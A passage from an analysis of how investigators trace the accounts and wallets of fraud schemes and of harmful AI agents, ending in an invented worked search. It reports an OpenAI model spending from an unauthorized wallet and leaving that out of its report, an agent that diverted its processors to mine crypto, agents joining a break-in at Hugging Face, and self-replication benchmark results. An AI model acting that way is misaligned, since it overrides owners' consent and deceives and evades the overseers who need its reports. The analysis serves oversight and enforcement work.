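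Prosecutors sometimes don't know the total revenue either. In another case, the Department of Justice said that workers and their helpers got jobs at at least 64 American companies between April 2018 and August 2024. The department's revenue figure of $866,255 covers only ten of them. If the other 54 paid similar amounts, the total would be about $5.5 million, although prosecutors may have chosen the ten because they paid the most.

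Arresting one helper also leaves the stolen identities available to others. In November 2023, after the search of Chapman's home, employers again submitted two of the identities from her case to E-Verify. The Department of Justice announced another round of actions against similar schemes in November 2025. HR Dive reported that a court sentenced Wang to 108 months in prison in April 2026 and another helper, Zhenxing Wang, to 92 months.

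Investigators may learn more from people who supply accounts to many workers at once. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, allegedly managed as many as 871 false or borrowed identities and sold or rented accounts on job sites and at money transmitters. One of his customers had a laptop sent from one of Didenko's laptop farms to Chapman's, which showed that the two groups were connected. A search for Didenko's name would miss accounts held under those identities, but his business records could reveal many of them.

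This kind of business extends well beyond North Korea. FinCEN describes online markets where scam center operators buy account creation and money laundering services. Professional launderers then move the proceeds through networks of mules. A mule's bank can correctly verify the mule's identity and still have no record of the person giving the instructions.

### Following stolen money on a public ledger

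Around 21 February 2025, hackers stole roughly $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed a North Korean operation that the bureau calls TraderTraitor and listed 51 cryptocurrency addresses connected to the operation.

An address works somewhat like an account number, but no bank issues it. Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, record every transfer on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. It shows the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time. An analyst who knew which Bybit address the thieves had emptied could therefore follow the money from address to address without a subpoena. An analyst who knew the address of a wallet that an AI agent controlled could do the same.

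A bank has a name for each customer, though the name may be stolen. Investigators need legal process to see the payments, and each bank sees only its own part of the trail. A public ledger shows everyone the whole trail but includes no names.

The FBI took five days to attribute the theft, while banks have two weeks to answer a Section 314(a) request. But the FBI identified only a country and a group of hackers, not the person who held the keys to any address. It published 51 addresses, but by then the thieves had spread the money over thousands of addresses on several blockchains. Even if there were only 2,000, the FBI's list would cover less than 3 percent of them.

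For crypto wallets, though, the share of money that analysts can still follow is a better measure of completeness than the number of addresses they find. Opening a bank account takes an identity and some effort, while software can create thousands of addresses at almost no cost. A search that found 90 percent of a thief's addresses might miss the one that held most of the money.

#### Grouping addresses by owner

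To work out which Bitcoin addresses belong to the same person, analysts rely heavily on the shared-input rule. Suppose a payment draws on money at addresses A, B and C. Spending from each address requires its own secret key, so all three probably have the same owner. If a later payment draws on both C and D, then D joins the group. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, pointed out this loss of privacy in the 2008 paper that proposed the currency.

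The rule fails when a service combines payments from several strangers in one transaction, because it then treats the strangers as one person. Any link between two groups of addresses merges them, so one mistake could combine a group of 40 with an unrelated group of 60 and attribute all 100 addresses to one suspect. The rule also misses addresses that their owner never uses together. When it groups an exchange's addresses, it identifies the company holding the coins but not the customers who own them.

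On Ethereum, where the FBI's 51 addresses are, an ordinary transaction has only one sending address, so the shared-input rule does not apply and analysts look for other connections. A new address needs some ether to pay transaction fees, and the address that supplied it may have the same owner. Two addresses that send money to the same customer's deposit address at an exchange probably belong to that customer. When money moves between blockchains, analysts can compare the amounts and times on both chains.

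These clues are weaker than a shared signature because, for example, a single exchange supplies ether to huge numbers of unrelated customers. It makes sense to treat a group of addresses as a lead, much like a match from a bank, and to look for independent evidence before freezing anything.

#### Where someone can freeze the money

Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether at an address whose keys a thief holds, so the money has to reach a company that can stop it. The FBI asked exchanges and services that move money between blockchains to block transactions connected to the Bybit theft. It expected the thieves to eventually convert the money to ordinary currency, and an exchange that handled the conversion could hold the funds and check who had opened the account.

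Companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar, can act earlier. The largest issuers can freeze the tokens at an address without knowing who controls it, whereas a bank search usually starts with a name.

The GENIUS Act, a US law enacted in July 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. It also treats them as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, and federal agencies are writing the detailed rules. The freezing requirement won't apply to bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer. A thief can also exchange stablecoins for something else before an order arrives.

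Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, published estimates of what had happened to the stolen money, which he valued at $1.4 billion:

| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | Lost from view | Frozen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| 21 April | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

The share of the money that analysts could not trace fell and then rose. It fell either because they found money they had lost track of or because they changed how they counted. The frozen share hardly changed. Two months after the theft, analysts could still trace more than two thirds of the money, but companies had frozen only about $54 million of it. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team froze 58 percent of the money in the cases it took on in 2025. The team chose its cases and usually knew which bank to call, so the comparison favors the banks. Still, it shows that tracing stolen money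 can be of little use when none of the companies it passes through can stop it.

#### From an address to a person

When stolen cryptocurrency reaches an exchange, investigators can ask the exchange for its customer's identity, but the customer may have used a false one, as the IT workers did. In February and March 2022, two North Koreans working under false identities allegedly stole about $915,000 in cryptocurrency from companies that had hired them. They sent it through a service that mixes many users' money to hide its origin. The money then went to exchange accounts that two other North Koreans controlled under aliases, using fraudulent Malaysian identity documents.

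Searching those exchanges for the men's real names would have found nothing. Investigators still identified the accounts and charged all four men by name in June 2025, more than three years after the thefts. Mixing the money had not hidden it permanently, although the Department of Justice's announcement did not explain how investigators traced the mixed funds. The four men were still at large.

Exchanges, analysts and police each hold part of the evidence about who controls a wallet, and participants at the October 2026 GCFFC summit concluded that no institution was responsible for combining it. They proposed a public-private Wallet Attribution Center with a common method and a secure way to exchange data. A common method would help an investigator judge how far to trust another organization's claim that two addresses have the same owner. The center would still depend on exchanges for names,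 and the exchanges had the wrong names in the 2022 thefts.

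## How AI agents get access to money

The holder of a bank account is always a person or legal entity, even when software operates the account. *Crypto Asset Wallet Due Diligence in the Era of AI* (Lazard, Favaedi and Gerken, 2026), a guide from the consultancy Crowe, warns that a bank may therefore verify its customer without knowing who or what is moving the money. An AI agent can spend through an account or card that belongs to its operator, the person or organization that runs it. It can also use a payment credential that a company has issued for agents, or an account or wallet it has obtained for itself. An investigator would need to look for evidence in a different place in each case.

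### The operator's own accounts

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune. Dots compete with Meta's Muse. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October, CNA reported.

Some users give an agent their bank password. *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), found that major US banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. These agents generally had the customer's login and permission. Most banks require customers to log in themselves. Many can't tell whether the customer asked for what the agent did, and one executive said it was hard to distinguish an agent that a customer had authorized from one that had broken in.

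Banks have also seen agents contact call centers or take steps that their users did not seem to have requested. These reports come from unnamed sources and don't describe any particular transfer, and Morgan Stanley told Axios it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Rick Wurster, the chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, has said on the record that Schwab blocks agents that try to log in for clients (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). He put the number at dozens of attempts a week, according to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. That is tiny compared with 10 million Muse accounts, but Schwab can count only the agents it recognizes.

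These accounts are the easiest to find for an investigator who knows the operator, because they are in the operator's name. Proving who moved the money is harder. Suppose an operator denies ordering a $9,000 transfer. The bank has a record of a login with the operator's password. The company that runs the agent may have a log of the agent's steps, which would show whether the operator told it to make the transfer. Investigators would need both records, but a search of banks produces only the login record.

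JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are also restricting outside agents, though most banks let software read account information without moving money, or are moving toward allowing it. Schwab plans to let outside AI models connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI systems to other services. The models could check balances but not transfer funds. This would help investigators as well as customers, because Schwab would authenticate the connection and could record that software had made it.

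Agents may also make suspicious activity reports less informative. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, a December 2025 opinion piece, Gorelov imagines a customer whose agent checks her balance every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings. Banks designed their monitoring software to spot behavior abnormal for a human, so it could misclassify constant automatic transfers. If banks respond by reporting many harmless agents, a report about a harmful one will be harder to notice. If they set the software to ignore automated transfers, they may never report the harmful agent.

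### Payment credentials for agents

OpenAI retired its first shopping service, Instant Checkout, in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The service made frequent errors, and few merchants wanted to pay its fee. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* sets technical rules for passing on a buyer's payment details. Under these rules, the merchant or its payment provider processes the purchase like any other order, and a bank might see no sign that an agent was involved.

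Newer credentials can identify the agent. In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced a system that ties a substitute card number to a specific agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. The user can cap spending, restrict the merchants and decide which purchases need approval. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) adds that the companies eventually want coding agents to buy computing power this way. An investigator could then use a cloud company's records to connect the payment to the machines an agent runs on.

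OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November, initially for Dots users in the United States with a Pro subscription. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. The agent proposes a purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan.
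3. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.
4. The card network issues a payment token, which has its own card number, security code and expiry date. The agent and the merchant never see the real card details.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls the product the first wallet to combine hidden card details with a security check for every purchase. Purchases made with the wallet leave an unusually complete trail of records. The merchant has the order and the payment token, the card network can link the token to the card, and the bank that issued the card knows who the customer is. The approval record shows whether the customer agreed to the purchase.

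The tokens could still confuse an investigator who starts with the merchants. If an agent makes 40 purchases, each with a new token, the merchants will have 40 different card numbers, all leading to one account. A bank searching for the cardholder would find that account without any of the 40 numbers. An investigator who has only a token must first ask the network or the merchant's payment provider where it leads.

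The approval record will become less useful if users stop approving each purchase. OpenAI expects that users will eventually let their agents make purchases on their own, within limits on the amount, category or time period. The record might then show that a user allowed $500 a month for software, but not whether the user knew what the agent bought.

Adoption also depends on merchants. United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site. Other sites block agents by accident, and fraud systems sometimes reject agents' legitimate purchases.

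A card token only lets an agent spend money, while a crypto wallet also lets it hold savings and collect wages. In 2025 the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets software pay a website in stablecoins as part of an ordinary web request. The payment appears on a public ledger, but whether anyone can connect it to a person depends on who provides the wallet and what that company knows about its customer.

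### Accounts and wallets an agent obtains itself

If an agent opened a bank account without its operator's help, the bank would still have to record a name for it. The name might belong to the operator, to someone who lent it, or to a victim of identity theft, as with the North Korean IT workers' accounts. A self-hosted wallet doesn't need a name. Lazard and colleagues compare such wallets to cash, because whoever controls one can transfer its contents without an intermediary. In 2020, FinCEN proposed requiring institutions to record and report certain transfers involving these wallets, but it never finalized the proposal.

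*RepliBench* (2025), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, measures the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running without human help. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, copying the model's own files out of a secure system, installing them on new computers, and staying there. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 counting only the hardest version of each.

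The models could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled with financial companies' identity checks. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

The scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is:

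**1 − (1 − p)¹⁰**

This reaches 50 percent when *p* is about 6.7 percent, so a model that scores 50 percent would fail about 14 of every 15 attempts. That failure rate matters a great deal if a company locks out an applicant after one failure, but much less if an agent can apply to hundreds of companies.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reported a 60 percent success rate on its self-replication tests in 2025, up from 5 percent in 2023. Labs have released several generations of stronger models since both sets of tests, so the identity checks that stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not stop a current agent. The scores also combine many skills, so a model would not necessarily obtain a bank account in 60 percent of attempts.

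### Cases involving money

The clearest documented case of an agent spending funds without permission occurred on 26 June 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal research model to update a crypto trading app and run its code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. The model needed tokens to pay the fees, but nobody had given it a funded wallet. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model used tokens from a wallet it was not authorized to use, finished the task and left the spending out of its final report.

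The tokens had little real value. The model's logs show that it considered whether it had permission to spend them and decided that doing so was acceptable, partly because they had no cash value. OpenAI saw this reasoning as the main risk, because the model had substituted its own estimate of the harm for the owner's consent.

OpenAI found the payment on 25 September, 13 weeks after it was made, in an audit of earlier runs. It already had the logs, but nobody checked them for nearly all of that time. Sepolia's ledger is public, so anyone could have seen the payment the day it was made, but only OpenAI had the records connecting it to a model. OpenAI has since blocked internet access in similar tests and extended its monitoring to all model activity.

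The case was one of 19 that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company rated two of the latest cases "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

An agent can also try to make money from computers it already has. A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent in training had diverted some of its processors to mining cryptocurrency. According to a passage from the team's paper quoted in *AI compromised sandbox to mine crypto without prompting on its own initiative*, a firewall flagged unusual traffic. The researchers first took it for an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in. They did not report any earnings, so it isn't clear whether the agent ever held money.

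As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed case of an agent opening a bank account for itself or taking money of real value without its operator's approval. This is only modestly reassuring, because OpenAI took a long time to find a payment in its own records and many banks can tell little about who is using an account.

A single incident can also involve many agents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They used exposed login credentials and security flaws, and published reports of the break-in describe no payments. But if 700 agents with access to money worked together, investigators might have to examine 700 sets of logs, even if all the payments came from one card.

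### Know your agent

Banks verify customers under "know your customer" rules, and companies are now developing "know your agent" schemes. In *Know your agent*, Gordon (2026) reported from a forum in Macau that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, called this the next compliance challenge for financial firms.

Gorelov, who works at the advisory firm Klaros Group, argues that a bank should verify an agent's identity, origin and owner, and that the customer should define and consent to what the agent may do. The bank would then monitor the agent's behavior and keep it traceable. He suggests the Bank Secrecy Act might already require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. That seems right when a bank knows an agent is acting for someone, since the bank must identify the customer anyway. But no regulator appears to have adopted his reading for agents in general.

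Payment companies have gone further than banks. Visa and Mastercard have both released products for managing the risk of agents and are working with Ant International on a shared protocol, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026). *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports pilots at Visa, the business payment companies BILL and Billtrust, and JPMorgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys.

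| Scheme | What it connects | Who would hold the record | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | A user's approval to a purchase, and a token to a card | OpenAI and the card network | In limited use in the United States |
| Visa credentials for OpenAI's agents | A card token to a specific agent and the user's limits | Visa and OpenAI | Announced in June |
| Visa, Mastercard and Ant International protocol | An agent to an identity that several payment companies can check | Not settled publicly | In development |
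| Gorelov's framework | An agent to a verified customer and that customer's permissions | The bank | Proposal |

The schemes differ in what they count as an agent. One model can run as hundreds of copies, and a user can delete an agent and start another in seconds. An identifier for the model would be too broad, because millions of unrelated people may use the same model, while one for each copy could disappear before an investigator searched for it. A link to the operator is the most useful for finding accounts, because banks can look up the operator's name and tax number.

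An AI agent's operator can be hard to define. GCFFC included "know your agent" controls in its recommendations from the October 2026 summit, where participants described criminals renting AI agents. If someone rents an agent and uses it for fraud, these controls need to record the renter as well as the company that runs the software. Otherwise an investigator would find only a company with thousands of customers and have to search its records for the renter.

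A harmful agent that avoids these schemes will have no identifier to find. The schemes would help more if an operator registered an agent honestly and the agent later did something harmful. One identifier could then lead to every participating company that had dealt with the agent, provided those companies used the same identifier and would search for it. A shared protocol is therefore more promising than a separate numbering system at each card network.

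### What regulators have said

American regulators have discussed AI agents mostly as tools for financial firms. In January 2026 FINRA, which oversees brokerages, warned that agents its member firms were trying out could act beyond their intended authority, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin.

In April the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance on banks' models because the technology was new and changing quickly, according to the compliance vendor Middesk. The guidance covers systems that banks run for themselves, so even if it had included agents, it would have done little to help a bank whose customer shares a password with one.

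The U.S. Treasury sent Congress *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026) in March. According to Middesk, the report recommends AI for work such as reviewing cases and drafting the narratives of suspicious activity reports. This could help banks report AI agents faster, but it doesn't settle how banks should identify them.

FATF has addressed part of the problem in its work on crypto. According to Lazard and colleagues, FATF's March 2026 report identified direct transfers between self-hosted wallets as a key weakness of stablecoins, because no institution with anti-money laundering duties takes part. The concern applies whether a person or an agent holds the keys.

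FinCEN's public list of key terms, last updated in July 2026, had none for AI agents. It has terms for fuel theft, fraud against student aid programs and human trafficking during the World Cup. The closest is "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD," from the 2024 alert on deepfakes. A bank that used it to report an agent that logged in with a customer's real password would wrongly group the report with those on deepfakes.

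The SAR form records each subject as an individual or an entity and does not appear to have a field for an AI agent. A bank can still describe an agent in the narrative, along with its IP address and any identifier the bank has. But one bank might write "AI assistant" and another "automated login." Key terms, the standard phrases FinCEN asks banks to include in SARs, are meant to solve this kind of problem. FinCEN could add a key term for AI agents before it decides the harder questions about who is responsible for them.

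## A worked search for a harmful AI agent's accounts

An invented case can show how the channels would work together against an AI agent. Suppose the agent uses 12 accounts:

- 2 at American banks in its operator's name
- 4 at American banks in other people's names
- 1 at an American bank in the name of a shell company
- 2 at foreign banks
- 3 self-hosted crypto wallets

Before investigators can ask American banks about any of these through Section 314(a), they have to decide whom to name.

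### Whom a request could name

A Section 314(a) request must concern an individual, entity or organization that investigators reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorist activity. The regulation does not define "entity." The general definition of "person" in the Bank Secrecy Act rules, as given in the eCFR, lists individuals, companies, trusts and other groups, and ends with "all entities cognizable as legal personalities." American law doesn't treat software as a legal person, so an AI agent would not fit this definition. A lawyer could argue that "entity" is broader, because the drafters of Section 314(a) did not write "person." Even if that argument succeeded, a request naming an AI agent would find no match, because banks do not hold accounts in the names of AI agents.

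Investigators would instead have to name the operator, the shell company or the people whose names are on the accounts, and they must suspect each one they name. That could be a problem if the operator is innocent. Under the money laundering statute in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, moving the proceeds of a crime is laundering only if the person knows the money came from a crime. An operator who didn't know his agent stole money has not laundered it, and neither has an identity theft victim whose name is on an account.

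Early in a case this may not matter, because an attack from the operator's server is a reasonable ground for suspecting him. If he later shows that he knew nothing, investigators could not honestly certify another request about him. They would probably not need to, since an innocent operator has good reason to hand over his records and the agent's logs. Stolen identities are harder. Investigators might list a stolen name as the alias of an unknown suspect, but that assumes the impostor is human.

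*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, raises a similar question about identity checks. The rules assume human account holders, so it is unclear who the customer is when an agent controls a wallet. The survey describes one reading under which the company running the infrastructure must do identity checks for every agent on its platform. Investigators could then subpoena that company even if they could not identify the agent.

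### Computer crimes that make no money

An agent could do great harm without earning anything. Money laundering usually requires proceeds, meaning property obtained through a crime. The money laundering statute lists computer fraud and abuse among the crimes that can produce proceeds. But the computer crime law also covers trespassing, damage and espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014), and these may bring in no money.

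One exception is that sending money into or out of the US to promote a listed crime is money laundering even if the money came from a legal source.

| What happens | Would it probably count as money laundering? |
|---|---|
| An agent steals $400,000, and its operator knowingly moves the money between accounts | Yes |
| An agent wipes a hospital's files from an American server that the operator rented with his wages | No |
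| The operator sends his wages abroad to rent a server for the same attack | Yes |

The outcome is less clear if the agent rented the foreign server on its own initiative, because the statute requires an intent to promote the crime and the operator may have had none.

The terrorism ground is narrow too. Federal law defines terrorism as acts dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government, so an agent that shut down a hospital by accident would probably not qualify. If neither ground applied, investigators could not ask thousands of banks at once. They could still subpoena any bank they already knew about, because the regulation does not limit their other powers.

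### The search, day by day

In the invented case, the agent steals money, and investigators suspect that its operator is involved. The timeline assumes that companies take a week to answer a subpoena, FinCEN takes two days to approve a request, and foreign FIUs reply after 30 business days. An account counts as found when investigators know where it is and have evidence that the agent uses it.

On day 0 a company discovers that someone has broken into its payment system and sent $400,000 to an account at an American bank. It files a complaint, and the FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks the bank to freeze the account. The bank finds $90,000 left. The account is in the name of a man with no obvious connection to the break-in, and nobody suspects an AI is involved.

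The next day, investigators search the suspicious activity reports. They find nothing under the man's name. But the company's logs contain the IP address of the server behind the attack, and another bank has reported logins to a woman's account from that address. Investigators now have two accounts in two names. On day 2 they send subpoenas to the first bank and to the cloud company that rents out the server.

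The cloud company and the first bank both answer on day 9. The cloud company's customer is the operator, who ordered a server for running an AI agent and paid with a debit card linked to his own bank account. The first bank's statements show $250,000 going to a small company, and state records list the operator as its founder. Investigators now know of four accounts. They could question the operator now, but he may be the thief, so they wait.

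They send FinCEN a Section 314(a) request on day 10, naming the operator, the company and the two account holders. Naming the company is important because a bank that had recorded the operator as the company's owner could otherwise leave out the company's account. BankersOnline's *314(a) and Beneficial Ownership rules* quotes FinCEN guidance that the program does not require banks to report beneficial ownership information.

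FinCEN approves the request on day 12 and posts it on day 19. Investigators learn of the operator's second account on day 21. On day 33, the last day for replies, a bank reports another account in the name of the man from day 0. Banks also report two accounts that he uses for his own bills, and investigators have to tell these apart from his other accounts.

Meanwhile, the first bank asks other banks about the server's address under Section 314(b). According to the eCFR, a registered bank may discuss a customer who is on a Section 314(a) list as long as it does not reveal that FinCEN asked. One bank confirms the woman's account, which investigators already know about. The bank that holds the agent's last American account has not registered, so nobody asks it.

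The company's statements, which arrive on day 16, show payments to a bank in an EU country and to a business that sells stablecoins. On day 23, the seller answers a subpoena with the address of the wallet it sent the coins to. The public ledger shows that this wallet sent most of the coins to a second wallet and paid the second wallet's first transaction fees. Investigators treat both wallets as the agent's.

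FinCEN asks the EU country's FIU about the foreign account on day 18. It does not mark the request as urgent because the case so far is a $400,000 theft with an unusual technical detail. It might have if officials had agreed in advance on when an AI incident becomes an emergency. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for this in industry's safety frameworks.

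The FIU confirms on day 60 that the account belongs to the company and has sent money to a second EU country. FinCEN writes to that country on day 62 and on day 104 gets only an interim reply that a bank has not yet answered.

| Day | What produced the result | Accounts added | Found so far |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 0 | Victim's complaint | 1 in another person's name | 1 |
| 1 | Search of suspicious activity reports | 1 in another person's name | 2 |
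| 9 | Subpoenas to a bank and a cloud company | 1 operator's, 1 company's | 4 |
| 21 | Section 314(a) | 1 operator's | 5 |
| 23 | Crypto seller's records and the public ledger | 2 wallets | 7 |
| 33 | Section 314(a) | 1 in another person's name | 8 |
| 60 | Request to a foreign FIU | 1 foreign | 9 |
| 104 | Request to a second foreign FIU | None confirmed | 9 |

Investigators have found 9 of the 12 accounts. They found four of these through subpoenas and the public ledger, by following money and a server bill from one record to the next. They have not found the account at the unregistered bank or confirmed the second foreign one. The third wallet has never exchanged money with the other two, so they have no lead to it.

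The result depends heavily on the clues in the example. If neither the server bill nor the state's company records had carried the operator's name, investigators might have missed both of his accounts. They might also have started with only his name, for example because an AI company had reported him. Seven of the 12 accounts are at American banks and two of those seven are in his name, so even a perfect Section 314(a) search for him would have found only two accounts:

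7/12 × 2/7 × 1 = 2/12, or about 17 percent

### If the agent keeps opening accounts

The example assumes that the agent stops at 12 accounts. Suppose instead that it opens *r* new accounts a day and a search takes *T* days from approval to the last answer. About *r × T* accounts will appear in the meantime. If the agent opens one every two days and the search takes the full 28 days that Section 314(a) can require:

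0.5 × 28 = 14

That is more than the 12 accounts it started with. The calculation assumes that the rate is steady and that nobody closes accounts or refuses to open new ones.

| Days from approval to last answer | New accounts by then | Share of accounts that existed at approval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 28 | 14 | 46% |
| 14 | 7 | 63% |
| 4 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 96% |

A real search would miss only some of the 14 new accounts, because banks search their records during the last two weeks rather than on the day FinCEN approves the request. If every bank searched on the first day of those two weeks, about seven accounts would be too new to appear. But banks can report a new account only if it is under a name on the list, so an agent that used a new name for each account would escape the search however quickly the banks replied.

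At the same rate, the agent in the example would open another 30 accounts by day 60. If investigators found none of them, the nine accounts they had found would be 21 percent of the total instead of 75 percent.

As with the cryptocurrency stolen from Bybit, counting the money in an agent's wallets makes more sense than counting its addresses. This also helps with bank accounts, because an empty account is of little use to an agent. When the agent funds a new account from one that investigators are watching, they can see the payment. Freezing the watched account would stop the money but also end that source of clues.

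### Whether investigators could map a real agent's accounts

The best reason to expect success is that most agents have a human operator with a bank account. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with a wallet can make payments without human approval but remains under human control, because operators can still shut down its model or servers. An operator can also tell investigators which accounts the agent uses. In the example, a cooperative operator could have done this on day 9, while the search was still unfinished on day 104.

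Agents also need computing power, and the companies that sell it keep customer records. In the example, a cloud company's bill led investigators to the operator and his first account. Even if an agent opened an account in a company's name, the bank would have to record a human. FinCEN's guidance on identifying company owners, *CDD Rule FAQs*, explains that every company customer must name one individual with significant responsibility for running it, plus anyone who owns 25 percent or more. The name may be false, since a bank can generally rely on what the customer provides, but it gives investigators somewhere to start.

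An agent's payments are also digital, so they leave records that cash would not. For crypto, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) identifies exchanges, companies that hold customers' keys, and stablecoin issuers as points where someone can still intervene. In the example, investigators could have asked the issuer on day 23 to freeze the coins in the two wallets, before they had finished hearing from American banks.

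But many of these records may contain the wrong name or no name. The stablecoin issuer, for instance, might know nothing about the wallets' owner. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reported that US agencies want to limit issuers' identity checks to their direct customers, because checking everyone who holds the coins would be impractical. That seems a reasonable rule for issuers, but it leaves investigators dependent on whichever business sold the coins.

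The search would be much larger if the agent copied itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that copy themselves, obtain their own computing power and keep running after the organization that deployed them believes it has shut them down. If 20 copies each opened an account every two days, they would open 280 accounts in 28 days. Investigators could still trace the copies' actions to that organization, but its accounts might contain no information about the copies' accounts.

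Some agents might have no operator to find. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines such an agent as one that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources without a fixed human sponsor. Once it earned enough to cover its costs, it would need no payments from a human. But it would still have to pay for computing power, and the seller could identify the account or wallet that paid.

Such an agent may also be hard to deter. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that economic sanctions and legal liability may lose their effect on an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. This is a good argument against relying on deterrence but a weaker one against looking for the money, because freezing an account can stop an agent from paying for a server even if the threat of punishment doesn't deter it.

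If the agent pays for the computers it uses, investigators can follow the payments to the machines and to other accounts. If it breaks into computers instead, they may find neither by tracing its money. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face apparently involved no payments, so a search for the agents' accounts might have found nothing even if every bank had answered fully and correctly.

If an agent rents its computers and has a human operator, investigators would probably identify the operator and find a large share of the money within weeks. They would be much less likely to find every account, especially if the agent used accounts in other people's names or kept opening new accounts. Finding foreign accounts could take months even in a simple case.

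### Changes that would help

The example makes it possible to compare proposed changes by what each would have added.

| Change | Effect in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let banks search for device numbers, IP addresses and wallet addresses | Finds the last American account, for a total of 10 | New records and software at thousands of banks |
| Post the Section 314(a) request urgently | Last match on day 16 instead of day 33 | Unscheduled work for banks |
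| Link the EU's national registers | Finds the second foreign account by day 60, for a total of 10 | Wider access to everyone's account details |
| Give agents a shared identifier | Might identify the operator on day 1 | A common standard, and less privacy for users |

An urgent posting would be the easiest to arrange, because FinCEN already has the power to send one and set the deadline. The table assumes that FinCEN posts the request the day after approving it and gives banks three days to respond. FinCEN estimates that a search takes four minutes per subject and costs about $121 an hour. At those rates, searching for four subjects would cost the 12,726 institutions it expects to take part about $412,000 in total, most of which they would spend on an ordinary request anyway. Three days could be tight for a credit union that needs a day or two to review a request, so FinCEN could start with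 the largest banks.

FinCEN could also ask banks to watch for new accounts. Under the regulation, banks don't have to report accounts opened after a request "except as otherwise provided," so a particular request can require it. A standing request would shorten the delay in finding new accounts under a listed name to the time a bank takes to report them. Banks would have to check every new customer against the list, and innocent people with the same names could face repeated questions. Having the request expire, perhaps after 90 days, would limit both burdens.

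Searching for device numbers and IP addresses would find more of the accounts in borrowed names. It would probably require a new rule, since banks currently search for named subjects and use other details to tell similar names apart. The search itself might cost no more than a name search, but many banks would first have to store the data in searchable form. They would also have to deal with false links between people who share an internet connection.

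FinCEN has recently moved away from collecting more data like this. In November 2026 it withdrew a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border payments and extend the requirements to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. A rule limited to urgent cases and to data that banks already keep would have a better chance of being adopted.

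Linked registers would help because both foreign accounts are in the company's name and in the EU. The first FIU could have found the second account in the same search, so FinCEN would not have had to write to another country. The EU has already decided to connect its registers by July 2029, so the main remaining drawback is the security risk of letting more officials search more accounts. The link would not help find an account outside the EU.

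Agent identifiers look less useful for this case. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that companies record an agent's persistent identifier, its operator, the legal person behind it, the accounts it may use, and who can pause it or revoke its permissions. Investigators might have learned the operator's name from such a record without waiting for the cloud company. But an agent using a borrowed name would have no reason to present its identifier, so the search would still miss the same accounts. Banks and customers also disagree about whether agents should have access at all, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits over it.

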